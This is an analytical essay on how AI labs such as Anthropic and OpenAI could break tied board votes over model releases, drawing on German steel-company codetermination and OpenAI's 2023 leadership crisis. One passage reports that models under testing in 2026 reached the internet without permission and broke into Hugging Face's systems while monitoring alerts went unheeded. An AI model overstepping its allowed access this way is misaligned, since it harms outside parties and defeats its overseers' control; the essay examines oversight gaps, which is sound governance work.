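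Nothing suggests that the directors voted this way. Razavi owed her seat to investors, not the founders, so she had no particular reason to side with the Amodeis. If she had joined the trust's three directors, there would have been no tie. A disagreement over safety might also have put Razavi and one of the Amodeis on opposite sides. But the rule gave the chief executive a good deal of protection against losing a vote.

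The exception for conflicts of interest probably would not have kept him out of a vote on a release. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, which at the offer price of $83 were worth nearly $20 billion. A successful launch could raise their value considerably. But it would do the same for every other shareholder's stock, and company law usually looks for an interest that the other shareholders do not have. (Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of these holdings, which weakens the financial motive without removing it.)

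Anthropic adopted a new charter when it listed. It is unclear whether the casting vote survived or whether the trust has filled its fourth seat on the board. The vacancy mentioned in accounts of the prospectus is among the five trustees, not on the board. The table shows the result of a contested vote in each case, assuming that directors elected by the same body vote together.

| | The chief executive has a casting vote | He has none |
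|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled | The trust's four directors win | The trust's four directors win |
| The trust's fourth seat empty | The chief executive's side wins | The motion fails |

A full board of seven can still tie if a director is absent, abstains or has to step aside because of a conflict of interest, so Anthropic could need a tie rule even after the trust fills the seat. Of the four cases, only the bottom-right one gives a neutral member much to do. In the other three, one side already wins and would have little reason to let an outsider decide.

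### What happens when the founders disagree

If most of Anthropic's founders can't agree on how to vote the founders' share, its votes follow the split among the Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

If all seven founders vote yes or no, there is always a majority. But suppose one has left and the other six split three to three over a shareholder proposal. If 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, the votes of the founders' share split the same way, and the proposal passes with 60% overall. The Class A shareholders then decide the matter, although the prospectus warns them that they will generally not change the outcome "regardless of how they vote."

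So Anthropic already lets its Class A shareholders, who include outsiders as well as the founders, break one kind of tie. They are not neutral in most of the senses that matter for a release, since they own stock and presumably want it to rise. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. The rule cannot settle a tie on the board, because it applies only to votes by shareholders, such as the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

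Four of the seven founders together can direct the share today, but as founders leave, two of three could direct it. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with members serving three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only about a third of it in any year. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over once enough of them have gone.

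### Who can overrule the trust

How secure the trust's four seats are depends on the rules for abolishing the trust, which outsiders could not read for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust under terms Anthropic had not published. It argued that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still described a "kill switch" that a supermajority of investors could use.

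loops found that Anthropic's charter required the trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several classes of stock, to turn the trust's share into ordinary stock. Any way of dissolving the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic kept private until it filed the agreement with the prospectus.

After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can't overrule the trust alone but can if the employees join them. On his reading, Class E stock has some importance, though it gives its holders no money and a vote on very little. It goes to staff other than the co-founders, and anyone who leaves for a competitor loses it.

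The staff's response is hard to predict. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might defend the trust if it held back a dangerous model. But they also spend months building each model and may resent it when directors chosen by four trustees keep it from the public. The founders and employees would be unlikely to abolish the trust over a six-week delay, but they might if its directors blocked every release for a year. Their power to abolish the trust can influence decisions even if they never use it, because a trust-elected director who knows how much the staff will tolerate has a reason not to exceed it. The German shareholders' last resort affects the choice of a neutral member in much the same way.

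Another danger is that nobody enforces the agreement against the trust or the company. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can enforce it. Outside shareholders can too, but Sharma shows that few are likely to qualify. An investor or group needs at least 10% of the relevant votes, not counting the founders' special share or shares that trustees own. It must have held that stake continuously for at least a year and must keep it until the lawsuit ends.

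At a company worth around $1.5 trillion, qualifying probably requires shares worth roughly $100 billion. Nobody who first bought at the listing could qualify before November 2027. The public therefore has almost no way to object if the trustees and the founders reach an understanding that departs from the agreement, though shareholders keep other legal remedies against the company.

### OpenAI's two boards

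At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them, as Not For Private Gain explains. Because no second body elects directors, the rules don't split the board into two camps. Camps form only if the directors come to disagree, as they did before Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023.

The Foundation's board can replace the company's directors, so in theory it could settle a tie among them. But the two boards overlap heavily, with members in common including Taylor, Vélez and Vince. If the company's directors split evenly over a release, most of the same people would have to vote as Foundation directors on whether to dismiss some of themselves, and they would probably split the same way.

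People who sit only on the Foundation's board might then cast the deciding votes. One of them is Christiano, who has no vote on the company's board. He could help dismiss a director who favoured an early launch, but he could not vote to delay the launch for six more weeks of testing.

The directors' duty to consider only the mission in safety and security matters does not prevent a tie either. If five directors sincerely believe that a quick release serves humanity and five believe the opposite, the board is tied even though all ten have followed the rule. Directors could also disagree about which questions are safety matters. Whether to do more testing clearly is one, but how many customers get a model in its first week could be a safety question, a commercial question or both.

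The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is a more practical safeguard, because it can act while the company's directors are tied. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. The full board can also delay a release. Senior managers brief the committee on the safety tests for major models. According to The Decoder, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired an earlier line-up of the committee, which included the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman.

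Its remit is wide. "We're not just talking about existential concerns here", Kolter said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025). The remit would cover a chatbot that harms people's mental health as well as a model that helps someone build a weapon.

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, that the committee had delayed model releases. This is better evidence that it has used its power than anyone has for the neutral members of German boards. If the managers wanted to launch and the committee held them back, it has real power over them, but managers who already had doubts may have welcomed a request for more time.

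The committee could also tie, since Fortune described it in late 2025 as a panel of four. It has to act to stop a release, so a tie would let the release go ahead unless the committee has a special rule for ties. If nobody has left, Christiano's arrival would make it a panel of five, which could tie only when someone abstains or is away. Three members could then delay a model that every other director wanted to launch. A neutral director on the company's board would not change that, because the committee's power does not depend on how the board votes.

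### Founders with a majority of the votes

At several other large AI developers, the founders' votes decide who sits on the board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a narrow majority of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg controls the vote at Meta, and Elon Musk does at SpaceX, which owns the AI business he founded as xAI. All three companies have shares with extra votes, which is a common arrangement. According to Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Directors at these three companies could still split evenly over a decision about a model, but the founders can replace opponents when they come up for election, so a tie would last only as long as the founders allowed. They could replace a neutral director in the same way, unless they first gave up the power to remove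 her.

### How a release gets decided

Most model releases at Anthropic do not depend on a board vote. Before each release, the company's Frontier Red Team checks whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict who can use it or withhold it from general use.

According to Sharma, two executives have the final say under Anthropic's published safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company writes a report on the risks, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the resulting plan can proceed. The policy covers plans to develop models as well as to release them.

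The board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee this work. In October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust rather than chosen by the founders. OpenAI's committee has more power because it can stop a decision, not just oversee it. If Narasimhan and Liddell disagreed, they would have to leave the matter to the managers or take it to the full board.

One kind of release does need directors' approval. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its model adds relatively little risk, given the risks that other developers' systems already pose, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report.

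In the invented dispute, a rival has just released a comparable model. If Anthropic's managers argued that their own model was safe because the tests were reassuring, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could decide by themselves. If the managers argued instead that the rival's model had already introduced the danger, the decision would have to go to the board and the trust. The managers have a large influence on which reasons the report gives, so a company in a hurry would be somewhat tempted to play down the argument about rivals.

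Once the question reached the board, a tie would block the release. But if the casting vote still existed after the listing and the trust's fourth seat were still empty, the chief executive could break the tie, settling a dispute over a risk assessment he had already judged adequate. The trust's separate approval would then be the only remaining check. The four trustees could also tie, and unless the trust has a rule for ties, two of them would be enough to withhold its approval.

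This is an unusual amount of direct power for the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported four days before the filing that the trust could block important decisions. The prospectus itself denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI points out. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Trustees normally influence models only through the directors they choose and the advice they give, but the safety policy gives them a veto in the one case where Anthropic's excuse is that others are doing the same thing. (The charter before the listing also required notice to the trust before the company transferred a sufficiently capable model to someone else, so that its directors had a chance to object.)

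OpenAI's process is similar. Managers prepare a release and brief the Safety and Security Committee on the tests, and the launch can go ahead unless the committee or the board delays it. The people briefing the committee may want to release the model, so the committee can use its power to delay well only if what they tell it is accurate and complete.

Most releases at both labs therefore go ahead unless directors intervene, so a neutral member could help only the safety directors. When Anthropic relies on its argument about rivals, the release needs the board's approval, and a neutral member could help only the directors who favor it. Neither group should agree to the seat before it knows which kind of question will come up more often. The two groups would also have to agree on which decisions go to the board, since a neutral member can't break a tie over a question that two executives have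 already settled.

Boards have even less say over training runs. At Anthropic the same two executives judge the plans for developing a model. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but by then the training is over, and a finished model can do harm before release if it misbehaves inside the company or somebody steals it. Directors probably influence training mainly through their control of spending. Anthropic has made commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Zinner notes that it orders capacity well before it expects to use it. A board would almost certainly vote on contracts of that size. But at the time of the vote, nobody knows what the models trained on those computers will be able to do, so the commercial and safety directors have little to disagree about. By the time they have more, the company already has to pay for the computing, with about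 $70.7 billion of the commitments falling in the twelve months after September 2026.

Suppliers without votes can add to this pressure. Some of Google's financing for Anthropic depends on revenue targets, according to Rijo, so a six-week launch delay could conceivably put funding at risk as well as sales. Zinner cautions that having such contractual rights does not mean any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

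Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, its finance chief should work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and pay. The directors would then know whether the company could afford to wait. Without that estimate, a neutral member who votes for caution may choose a delay the company can't afford, and the other directors would have good reason to reopen the question the following week.

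## Where the comparison with German steel boards holds and where it fails

The claim that neutral members have worked well on German coal and steel boards is plausible but unproven. Even if it is true, a lab that copies the seat assumes that its own board resembles a steel company's in the ways that matter. The argument for that assumption has five premises.

1. Two sides hold equal numbers of seats, and neither can take the other's away.
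2. Each side has power outside the boardroom, so both would rather settle than fight.
3. The board can split its disputes or trade one against another, and it can correct its mistakes.
4. Directors may speak for the group that elected them.
5. The tiebreaker can learn enough about a question before she has to vote on it.

If all five conditions hold at a lab, a jointly chosen tiebreaker should do about as well there as in a steel company. If the second fails, one side can undo the tiebreaker's vote the next day, and if the fifth fails, she has to guess how to vote. But a lab could probably manage if the fourth were only partly met.

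### Seats that neither side can take away

A German steel company's shareholders can't vote to abolish the employees' half of the board, because the seats come from a statute that only parliament can change. No American law reserves board seats for safety, so a lab would have to write the equal split into its own charter, which shareholders can amend.

In their account for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who designed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust called the stockholders' power to overrule it a failsafe. They made the required majority grow over time because they expected the need for commitment to increase as the technology became more powerful. The trust's seats therefore become more secure each year, but a large enough majority of stockholders can still overrule the trust.

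A charter can offer stronger protection, because Delaware allows it to require a separate vote of a single class of stock before anyone changes that class's rights. A lab could therefore give the holders of the safety seats a veto over abolishing those seats. Outsiders can also take part. OpenAI needs its nonprofit's written approval before it creates new stock with votes for directors, and the nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to any reduction of its own rights, according to Not For Private Gain. The approval is a weak safeguard, because most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. The notice is more useful because it gives the attorneys general time to object.

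So a lab could formally satisfy the first premise. None of the leading labs has, and whoever controls a lab now would have to give up votes to do it. German owners accepted equal seats in 1951 under threat of a strike, with the chancellor mediating. Whether equal seats would survive a serious quarrel at a lab depends mostly on the second premise.

### Power outside the boardroom

German steelworkers can stop production. Their union can strike for severance pay and retraining when a company plans to close a plant, as the Federal Labour Court confirmed in 2007, though it can't call a strike just to reverse a board vote, because German law ties strikes to collective bargaining. Shareholders can refuse to invest. Each side can therefore hurt the other badly, and losing a vote usually does a side less harm than an open fight would.

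In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their votes against the wishes of its chief executive, Sam Altman, its staff and its largest investor. The directors' stated reasons for dismissing Altman concerned his candour, and Helen Toner, one of the four who dismissed him, wrote afterwards that they had not wanted to slow the company's work, as Robison (2023) reported. The crisis is therefore better evidence of how much power a board's votes carry than of how directors vote on releases.

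Departures in 2023 cut OpenAI's board from nine members to six. Three of the remaining directors were founders of the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, did not work there. *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article based on more than 25 interviews and reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes a clash between Altman and other directors over who should fill the three open seats, which stayed empty.

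The vacancies changed who controlled the board. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, counts five of the original nine members as loyal to Altman, not counting Sutskever. Three of these allies left and Altman did not get them replaced, which led to what Mowshowitz calls a "deadlock of control". The three outsiders then needed Sutskever's vote for a majority of four out of six, and the board would tie if he sided with the other two founders.

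Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

On 16 November Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo all signed a document dismissing Altman, according to trial exhibits described in Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They also removed Brockman from the board. There was no tie to break, and a neutral seventh member could not have saved Altman by voting against them, since four of seven is still a majority.

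The next day, OpenAI's executives demanded that the directors resign that night. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. Sutskever confirmed the substance of this exchange under oath and said that he definitely disagreed with her at that point.

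Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and then his colleagues. By 20 November more than 700 of the 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might follow him unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

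The three outside directors were willing to take Altman back if the two sides could agree on new board members. Altman's side suggested candidates including Penny Pritzker, a former commerce secretary, and Diane Greene, who founded the software company VMware, but the two sides did not agree. Chang and colleagues reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was leading the talks, so the closest they had to a mediator was the head of OpenAI's largest investor.

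Everyone accepted Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers. Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, won approval early and helped with the negotiations. D'Angelo proposed Summers, a former Treasury secretary, on 21 November, and Altman liked the idea. Summers spoke with D'Angelo, Altman and Nadella, and said he wanted to be sure he could act as a broker. Altman then dropped his demand for a board seat and accepted an independent investigation of his conduct. He returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, which now consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo.

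Both sides had power in this fight, though far from equal power. Altman could take the staff to Microsoft. The directors could refuse to resign, and they exchanged their resignations for the investigation, a seat for D'Angelo and a board without Altman, though he has since rejoined it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left, Piedmont Exedra reported.

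Sutskever testified that within a day or two of the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles.

#### What safety directors have behind them

A lab's safety researchers are the obvious counterpart to the steelworkers, whose strikes leave the company with no steel to sell. If the researchers walked out, the lab would run fewer tests but could keep selling its models, unless some rule required those tests before a launch.

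Leaving may also harm the cause they care about. Campbell told the jury she signed the letter calling for Altman's return because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. OpenAI dissolved her team about a year later, and she left. A striking steelworker, by contrast, expects to get the same job back on better terms, which makes the threat to strike believable.

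Engineers who build the models would have much more power if they took the safety directors' side, but in 2023 they took the other side. They might support the safety directors in a decision about launching a model they themselves thought dangerous, but the directors could not count on it.

Public officials are another possible source of support. After the security incident of summer 2026, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California can also penalise OpenAI for breaking the safety framework it publishes under state law. These are real sanctions, but slow, and a safety director can't trigger them the way a union can call a strike. Officials also tend to act after something has gone wrong, but she needs support before a launch.

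This makes the second premise look false for labs today. The best reply is that delaying a model for six weeks is much less provocative than dismissing a popular chief executive. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally asked for model delays twice and met no pushback. Staff did not revolt, and no director lost a seat over it. Directors can evidently enforce modest safety decisions without a large group of supporters behind them. It is doubtful that they could enforce large ones, such as refusing to release a model central to the company's plans for the year. A neutral member who sided with the safety directors on such a decision could win the vote and still be unable to enforce it, as happened to the four directors in 2023.

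### What a board can split, trade or take back

In practice, the yes-or-no question of whether to close a steel plant breaks down into many smaller ones. The two sides can bargain over how many of the 800 workers lose their jobs, when, and with how much severance pay. They can also trade the closure for investment at another site.

A lab's directors can trade as well. Suppose the commercial directors value an immediate launch at 6 points and doubling the safety team at −2, while the safety directors value the launch at −3 and the larger team at 5. Doing both leaves the commercial directors 4 points better off and the safety directors 2, so both groups should prefer the package to doing neither. The directors can also compromise on the launch itself by starting with a few customers, leaving out a risky feature or setting a date for a second look.

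Such trades stop working when one side expects a catastrophe. If the safety directors think the launch would lose them 50 points instead of 3, the package leaves them 45 points worse off, and no plausible budget makes up the difference. Also, when a steel company closes a plant, the people who lose from the closure can receive the compensation, and their representatives agree to it. But if an AI model hurts people outside the lab, the safety directors have traded away those people's safety, not their own.

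Most disputes at a lab are not about catastrophes, though, and a mistake matters less if the board can reverse it. Labs' decisions vary greatly in how easily they can be reversed.

| Decision | Can the company reverse it? | What remains if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Close a steel plant | Sometimes, at great expense | Workers who have moved away, and lost customers |
| Publish a model's weights | No | Every copy that anyone has downloaded |
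| Release a model on the lab's own computers | Yes, by withdrawing access | Harm already done, and text the model has already produced |
| Continue a training run | Yes, by pausing it | Anything the model did, or anyone stole, before the pause |
| Hold a model back | Yes, by releasing it later | Customers who went to a rival, and people who went without its benefits |

An AI lab's board could vote six to five to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who had them could then run the model and modify it, including by removing its safeguards. Few votes by a German board are as final. Even after closing a plant, a company can compensate, retrain or rehire people for years.

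A hosted release is much easier to undo, though not completely. Mowshowitz writes that Microsoft tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with users in India without the approval of the safety board that reviewed such launches. The results of that test entered the training data of later models, and he thinks it plausible that they permanently affected all of them. A lab that withdraws a model can also expect protests from customers who have built products on it.

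Pausing a training run appears to be practical even at the largest scale. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training and testing of its next model, Astra, which presumably left expensive computers idle or doing other work. On 28 August it said it had restarted its largest training run. But pausing is a good remedy only if a lab notices trouble early. The incident that prompted OpenAI's pause happened during testing, before any release, and the pause still could not undo what the models had done to another company.

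The third premise is therefore mostly true of hosted releases and pauses, but false of published weights. The hypothetical dispute over six weeks of testing is fairly close to the steel case if the lab plans to host the model. If it plans to publish the weights, one mistake is much worse than the other, because the lab can still release a model it wrongly held back but can't recall weights it wrongly published. A lab that wants to use the German arrangement could limit the neutral member's tiebreaking vote to decisions the lab can reverse.

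### Directors who speak for a group

Delaware directors owe the company and its stockholders two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its stockholders, not for themselves or whoever put them on the board.

The Court of Chancery applied this to directors with sponsors in its *Trados* decision of 2013. Venture investors had placed several directors on a software company's board, and the board approved a sale that paid the investors and left the common stockholders with nothing. The court held that the directors owed their duties to the common stockholders, even though other people had chosen them. (They escaped liability because the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale either.)

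Directors of a public benefit corporation have more to weigh, including the interests of the people their company affects and its stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law does not set how much weight each interest gets. It protects a director who has no conflict of interest and makes an informed decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance these interests, so a member of the public who fears a model cannot.

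A commercial director and a safety director can therefore both defend their votes on a six-week delay. The commercial director can give more weight to customers and investors, and the safety director to people whom a misused model might hurt. Neither may ignore any of the interests she must balance, or promise beforehand to vote with her group regardless of the test results. On safety and security, however, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission.

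The quarrel between Kwon and Toner in 2023 was partly about whom the directors owed a duty to. Kwon spoke as if it was the company. But the board belonged to a nonprofit, and David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Elon Musk, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and exists to pursue its mission. On that view Toner's remark was coherent, whether or not it was wise. A director of an ordinary public benefit corporation could not dismiss the stockholders' losses so easily.

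Read literally, then, the fourth premise is false in Delaware. It is also false in Germany, where employee members owe the same duty to the enterprise as other members and take no instructions. German boards rely on a weaker arrangement, in which a group elects directors who share its outlook and argue for it in good faith. Delaware allows this too, so the law is not a major obstacle.

The more important difference is that employee members of German boards have an electorate. They can ask workers what terms they would accept, and when they agree to a closure, the works council and union often accept it. Safety directors have no such electorate. If they accept four weeks of testing instead of six, the lab's safety staff, outside critics and people the model might harm have not agreed to anything. Settlements at a lab may be easier to reach because safety directors have no members to consult,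 but those settlements will have less authority outside the board.

The neutral member has the same legal duties as the other ten. She has to inform herself before she votes, and she has to think her vote is right for the company and its purpose. She cannot justify it by saying that it was the safety directors' turn to win, or that four weeks is halfway between two and six.

### Whether the tiebreaker can know enough

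A German supervisory board usually has time to consider a plant closure. Managers have to prepare figures on costs and orders, and outsiders with business experience can understand them. The employee members also get information that managers do not control, because some of them work in the plants and hear from the works councils.

Some of this already exists at labs. Anthropic's trustees have a broad right to request information, although the company can withhold confidential customer information or refuse requests whose cost would clearly exceed their benefit. At OpenAI, Kolter testified that besides its two formal requests, the Safety and Security Committee had often asked for more data before its final review of a model, and that these requests had themselves delayed the model. This shows that part-time directors can delay a planned release until they know more, and it is the strongest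 evidence for the fifth premise.

An unplanned event in the summer of 2026 tested the premise. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's later technical report made it possible to compare what happened with who knew about it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have known |
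|---|---|---|
| Late May | Models in testing reached the internet without permission | An internal team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and the test went on | On-call staff, who decided that it need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | The models' activity crashed an internal server; OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing | Staff involved in the repair |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
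| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | Everyone |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Axios both date the first warning to about a month before the June alert. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. On 6 July, even the leaders of incident detection and response did not know an important part of what the internal team had seen.

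It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee before the attack. Not For Private Gain, whose members have long criticised OpenAI's restructuring, looked for evidence that the committee took part in the earlier decisions or knew of the earlier failures, and found none either way. By 24 July OpenAI was saying that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident, according to Fortune (2026), but that concerns the committee's role after the attack. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, could not settle the question because OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported in August.

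If the committee did not know, a neutral director who relied on the same briefings would not have known either. If it did know, the testing continued because directors judged badly or lacked the power to stop it, not because they were uninformed. Neither possibility involves a tied vote. On-call staff made the decision of 27 June, and there is no sign that anyone put the question to directors.

About six weeks passed between the first warning and the attack, long enough to call several board meetings, so lack of time was not the main problem. The decision of 27 June was different, because a test that may be going wrong needs an answer within minutes or hours, and no board can act that fast. But if someone had told the directors what happened in May, they could have decided in early June what staff should do when such an alert came.

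OpenAI's earlier board had also complained about the information it received. According to the Daily Journal, Toner testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Silicon UK reported that she had previously said Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes worked. McCauley testified to real doubts about whether the board could trust what Altman told it. Altman denied at the trial that he was dishonest.

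Going around the chief executive left the outside directors dependent on another executive. Sutskever's 52-page memo to them relied heavily on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who later signed the letter for Altman's return. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences the memo described, and that it had not occurred to him to. He said he had since learned that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". A neutral member from outside the industry would have even fewer people to ask.

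A lab can fix much of this by copying a different part of the German arrangement. Employee members of a steel company's board hear bad news from the shop floor. A lab could similarly give its testing staff the right, and for certain events the duty, to report directly to the neutral member and the safety directors. The team that noticed the problem in May could then have reported it to them.

Delaware law is somewhat encouraging. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The plaintiff alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, and the court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set one up for a risk so central to the business. Model safety is surely as central to an AI lab. But the duty requires only a good-faith effort,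 so a board can satisfy it with a system that misses a great deal.

The fifth premise is reasonably secure for scheduled releases, where the directors can refuse to proceed until they get answers. For problems that arise during training and testing, where a tiebreaker can't help until the question reaches her, the premise is false unless the lab changes who reports to whom.

### What carries over

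The German device depends partly on both sides having chosen the person who decides, because this makes it harder for the losers to call the vote illegitimate. OpenAI's crisis is a rough comparison. On 19 November 2023 the board alone chose Emmett Shear, a founder of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Staff answered the announcement of his first meeting with rude emojis, and only about a dozen people came. Two days later both sides accepted Taylor and Summers, and the crisis ended.

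The comparison is imperfect because the second deal also brought Altman back, as the staff wanted. Still, his return had been on offer for days, and the two sides could not reach a deal until they agreed on directors. Sutskever, who lost his seat in the settlement, testified two years later that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence.

The incentive to settle should also carry over, since each group has a reason to propose something the neutral member could vote for. Altman's side and the outside directors spent most of that week making demands that only their own supporters would endorse. When Summers joined, Altman gave up the board seat he had been insisting on. He probably found that demand harder to defend to a broker than to press against an opponent, although by then he also knew he would get his job back.

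The second premise makes this incentive weaker at a lab than at a steel company. A chief executive who expects the staff to leave with him has less reason to care how the neutral member will vote. The incentive should work best in disputes too small to be worth a walkout, such as the length of a test or the number of customers in a first release, and these are probably most of a lab's disputes.

OpenAI's directors left three seats empty for months while the company was doing well, then agreed on two new directors in less than a week when it was close to collapse. In Germany, the threat of a strike produced the first agreement, and shareholders now have the final say, which keeps disagreements from continuing indefinitely. A lab that wants its neutral member in place before a crisis will need some other pressure to agree, such as a deadline after which neither group can fill any other board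 seat.

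## Other ways to settle a tied vote on a model release

A lab can settle a tied vote without finding one person whom both groups of directors trust. It could give one side's chair a second vote, seat three neutral members, rely on a court or a panel of experts, or let a safety objection expire after a set time. The invented dispute over six weeks of testing can illustrate each option.

### A second vote for one side's chair

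Most large German companies break ties with the chair's casting vote under the *Gesetz über die Mitbestimmung der Arbeitnehmer* (1976). Their supervisory boards have 12, 16 or 20 members, half representing shareholders and half representing employees. The chair gets a second vote only if the board votes again on the same question and ties again. An absent chair can submit both votes in writing, but the deputy can't cast the second vote.

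The first ballot for chair requires two thirds of the full board, which could in theory produce a chair both sides trust. On a board of 20, two thirds means 14 votes, so a candidate with all ten shareholder votes still needs four from the employees' members. If nobody gets 14, the shareholders' members elect the chair alone and the employees' members elect the deputy, so the shareholders' side can refuse a compromise and still choose the chair.

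Thyssenkrupp AG, the parent of Germany's largest steelmaker, has a 20-member board under this act, so it has a casting vote instead of a neutral member. In November 2023, while the company was cutting costs, the shareholders' side wanted to add two people to its three-member management board. All the employee members voted against this and lost, as Steitz and Käckenhoff (2023) reported for Reuters. The employee members said nobody had ever joined the management board over their objections before.

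The news report doesn't mention a casting vote, but the chair, Siegfried Russwurm, almost certainly used one. Under the 1976 act, such an appointment first needs two thirds of the members' votes. If the vote falls short, a committee of two members from each side has a month to propose someone, and a simple majority of all members is then enough. Ten votes out of 20 are not a majority, so the shareholders' side could win only at the last stage, when the chair has two votes.

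On 23 May 2024 Russwurm used his second vote again. The board approved the sale of 20% of the steel business to Czech billionaire Daniel Křetínský's energy company, against the votes of the employee representatives (thyssenkrupp, 2024). A week earlier, shop stewards had warned that they might oppose the sale without written assurances about jobs and sites (Steitz and Burger, 2024, *Thyssenkrupp board approves partial sale of steel unit to billionaire Kretinsky*). Jürgen Kerner, the union official who was the board's deputy chair, welcomed the investor in principle but called the deal a rushed separation of the steel unit from its parent and promised "fierce opposition".

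Thyssenkrupp acknowledged in its *annual report 2023 / 2024* (2024) that two matters that year had needed the casting vote. It added that both sides of the board wanted this last resort to be "an absolute exception". Outsiders can't easily check whether it has been. The board later extended the chief executive's contract to 2031, although Kerner had said he would vote against it because of "fundamental distrust". A spokesperson declined to tell Steitz and Käckenhoff whether Russwurm had needed his second vote.

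The steel deal lasted less than a year and a half. In October 2025 Křetínský agreed to hand back his stake and gave up plans for a joint venture, according to AIST's *thyssenkrupp Steel Stakeholder Ends Joint Venture Talks* (2025). Reuters reported that the talks had made no measurable progress since he bought the stake. Thyssenkrupp now preferred to negotiate with an Indian company, Jindal Steel, so the employees' opposition may have played no part in the failure. Still, the casting vote had produced a decision without ending the quarrel between the two sides.

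If the chair had a casting vote, a commercial chair at the lab would have the board vote twice on Monday morning and release the model by six votes to five, while a safety chair would hold it for six weeks by the same margin. A casting vote is the fastest and most predictable way to break a tie, but if the groups vote as blocs, the group without the chair always loses. Thyssenkrupp's shareholder members could win every vote but still say they want consensus, presumably because an angry workforce can cause trouble afterwards. Safety directors have much less power outside the boardroom, so a commercial chair at a lab would have less reason to save the second vote for exceptional cases. Anthropic's chief executive had a similar casting vote before the company's listing.

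A lab could instead give the extra vote to a safety director on releases and to a commercial director on everything else. Both groups would then have something to lose if relations broke down. But they would fight over which decisions count as releases. For example, a price cut that brings in ten million new users might spread a model's risks more than the original launch did.

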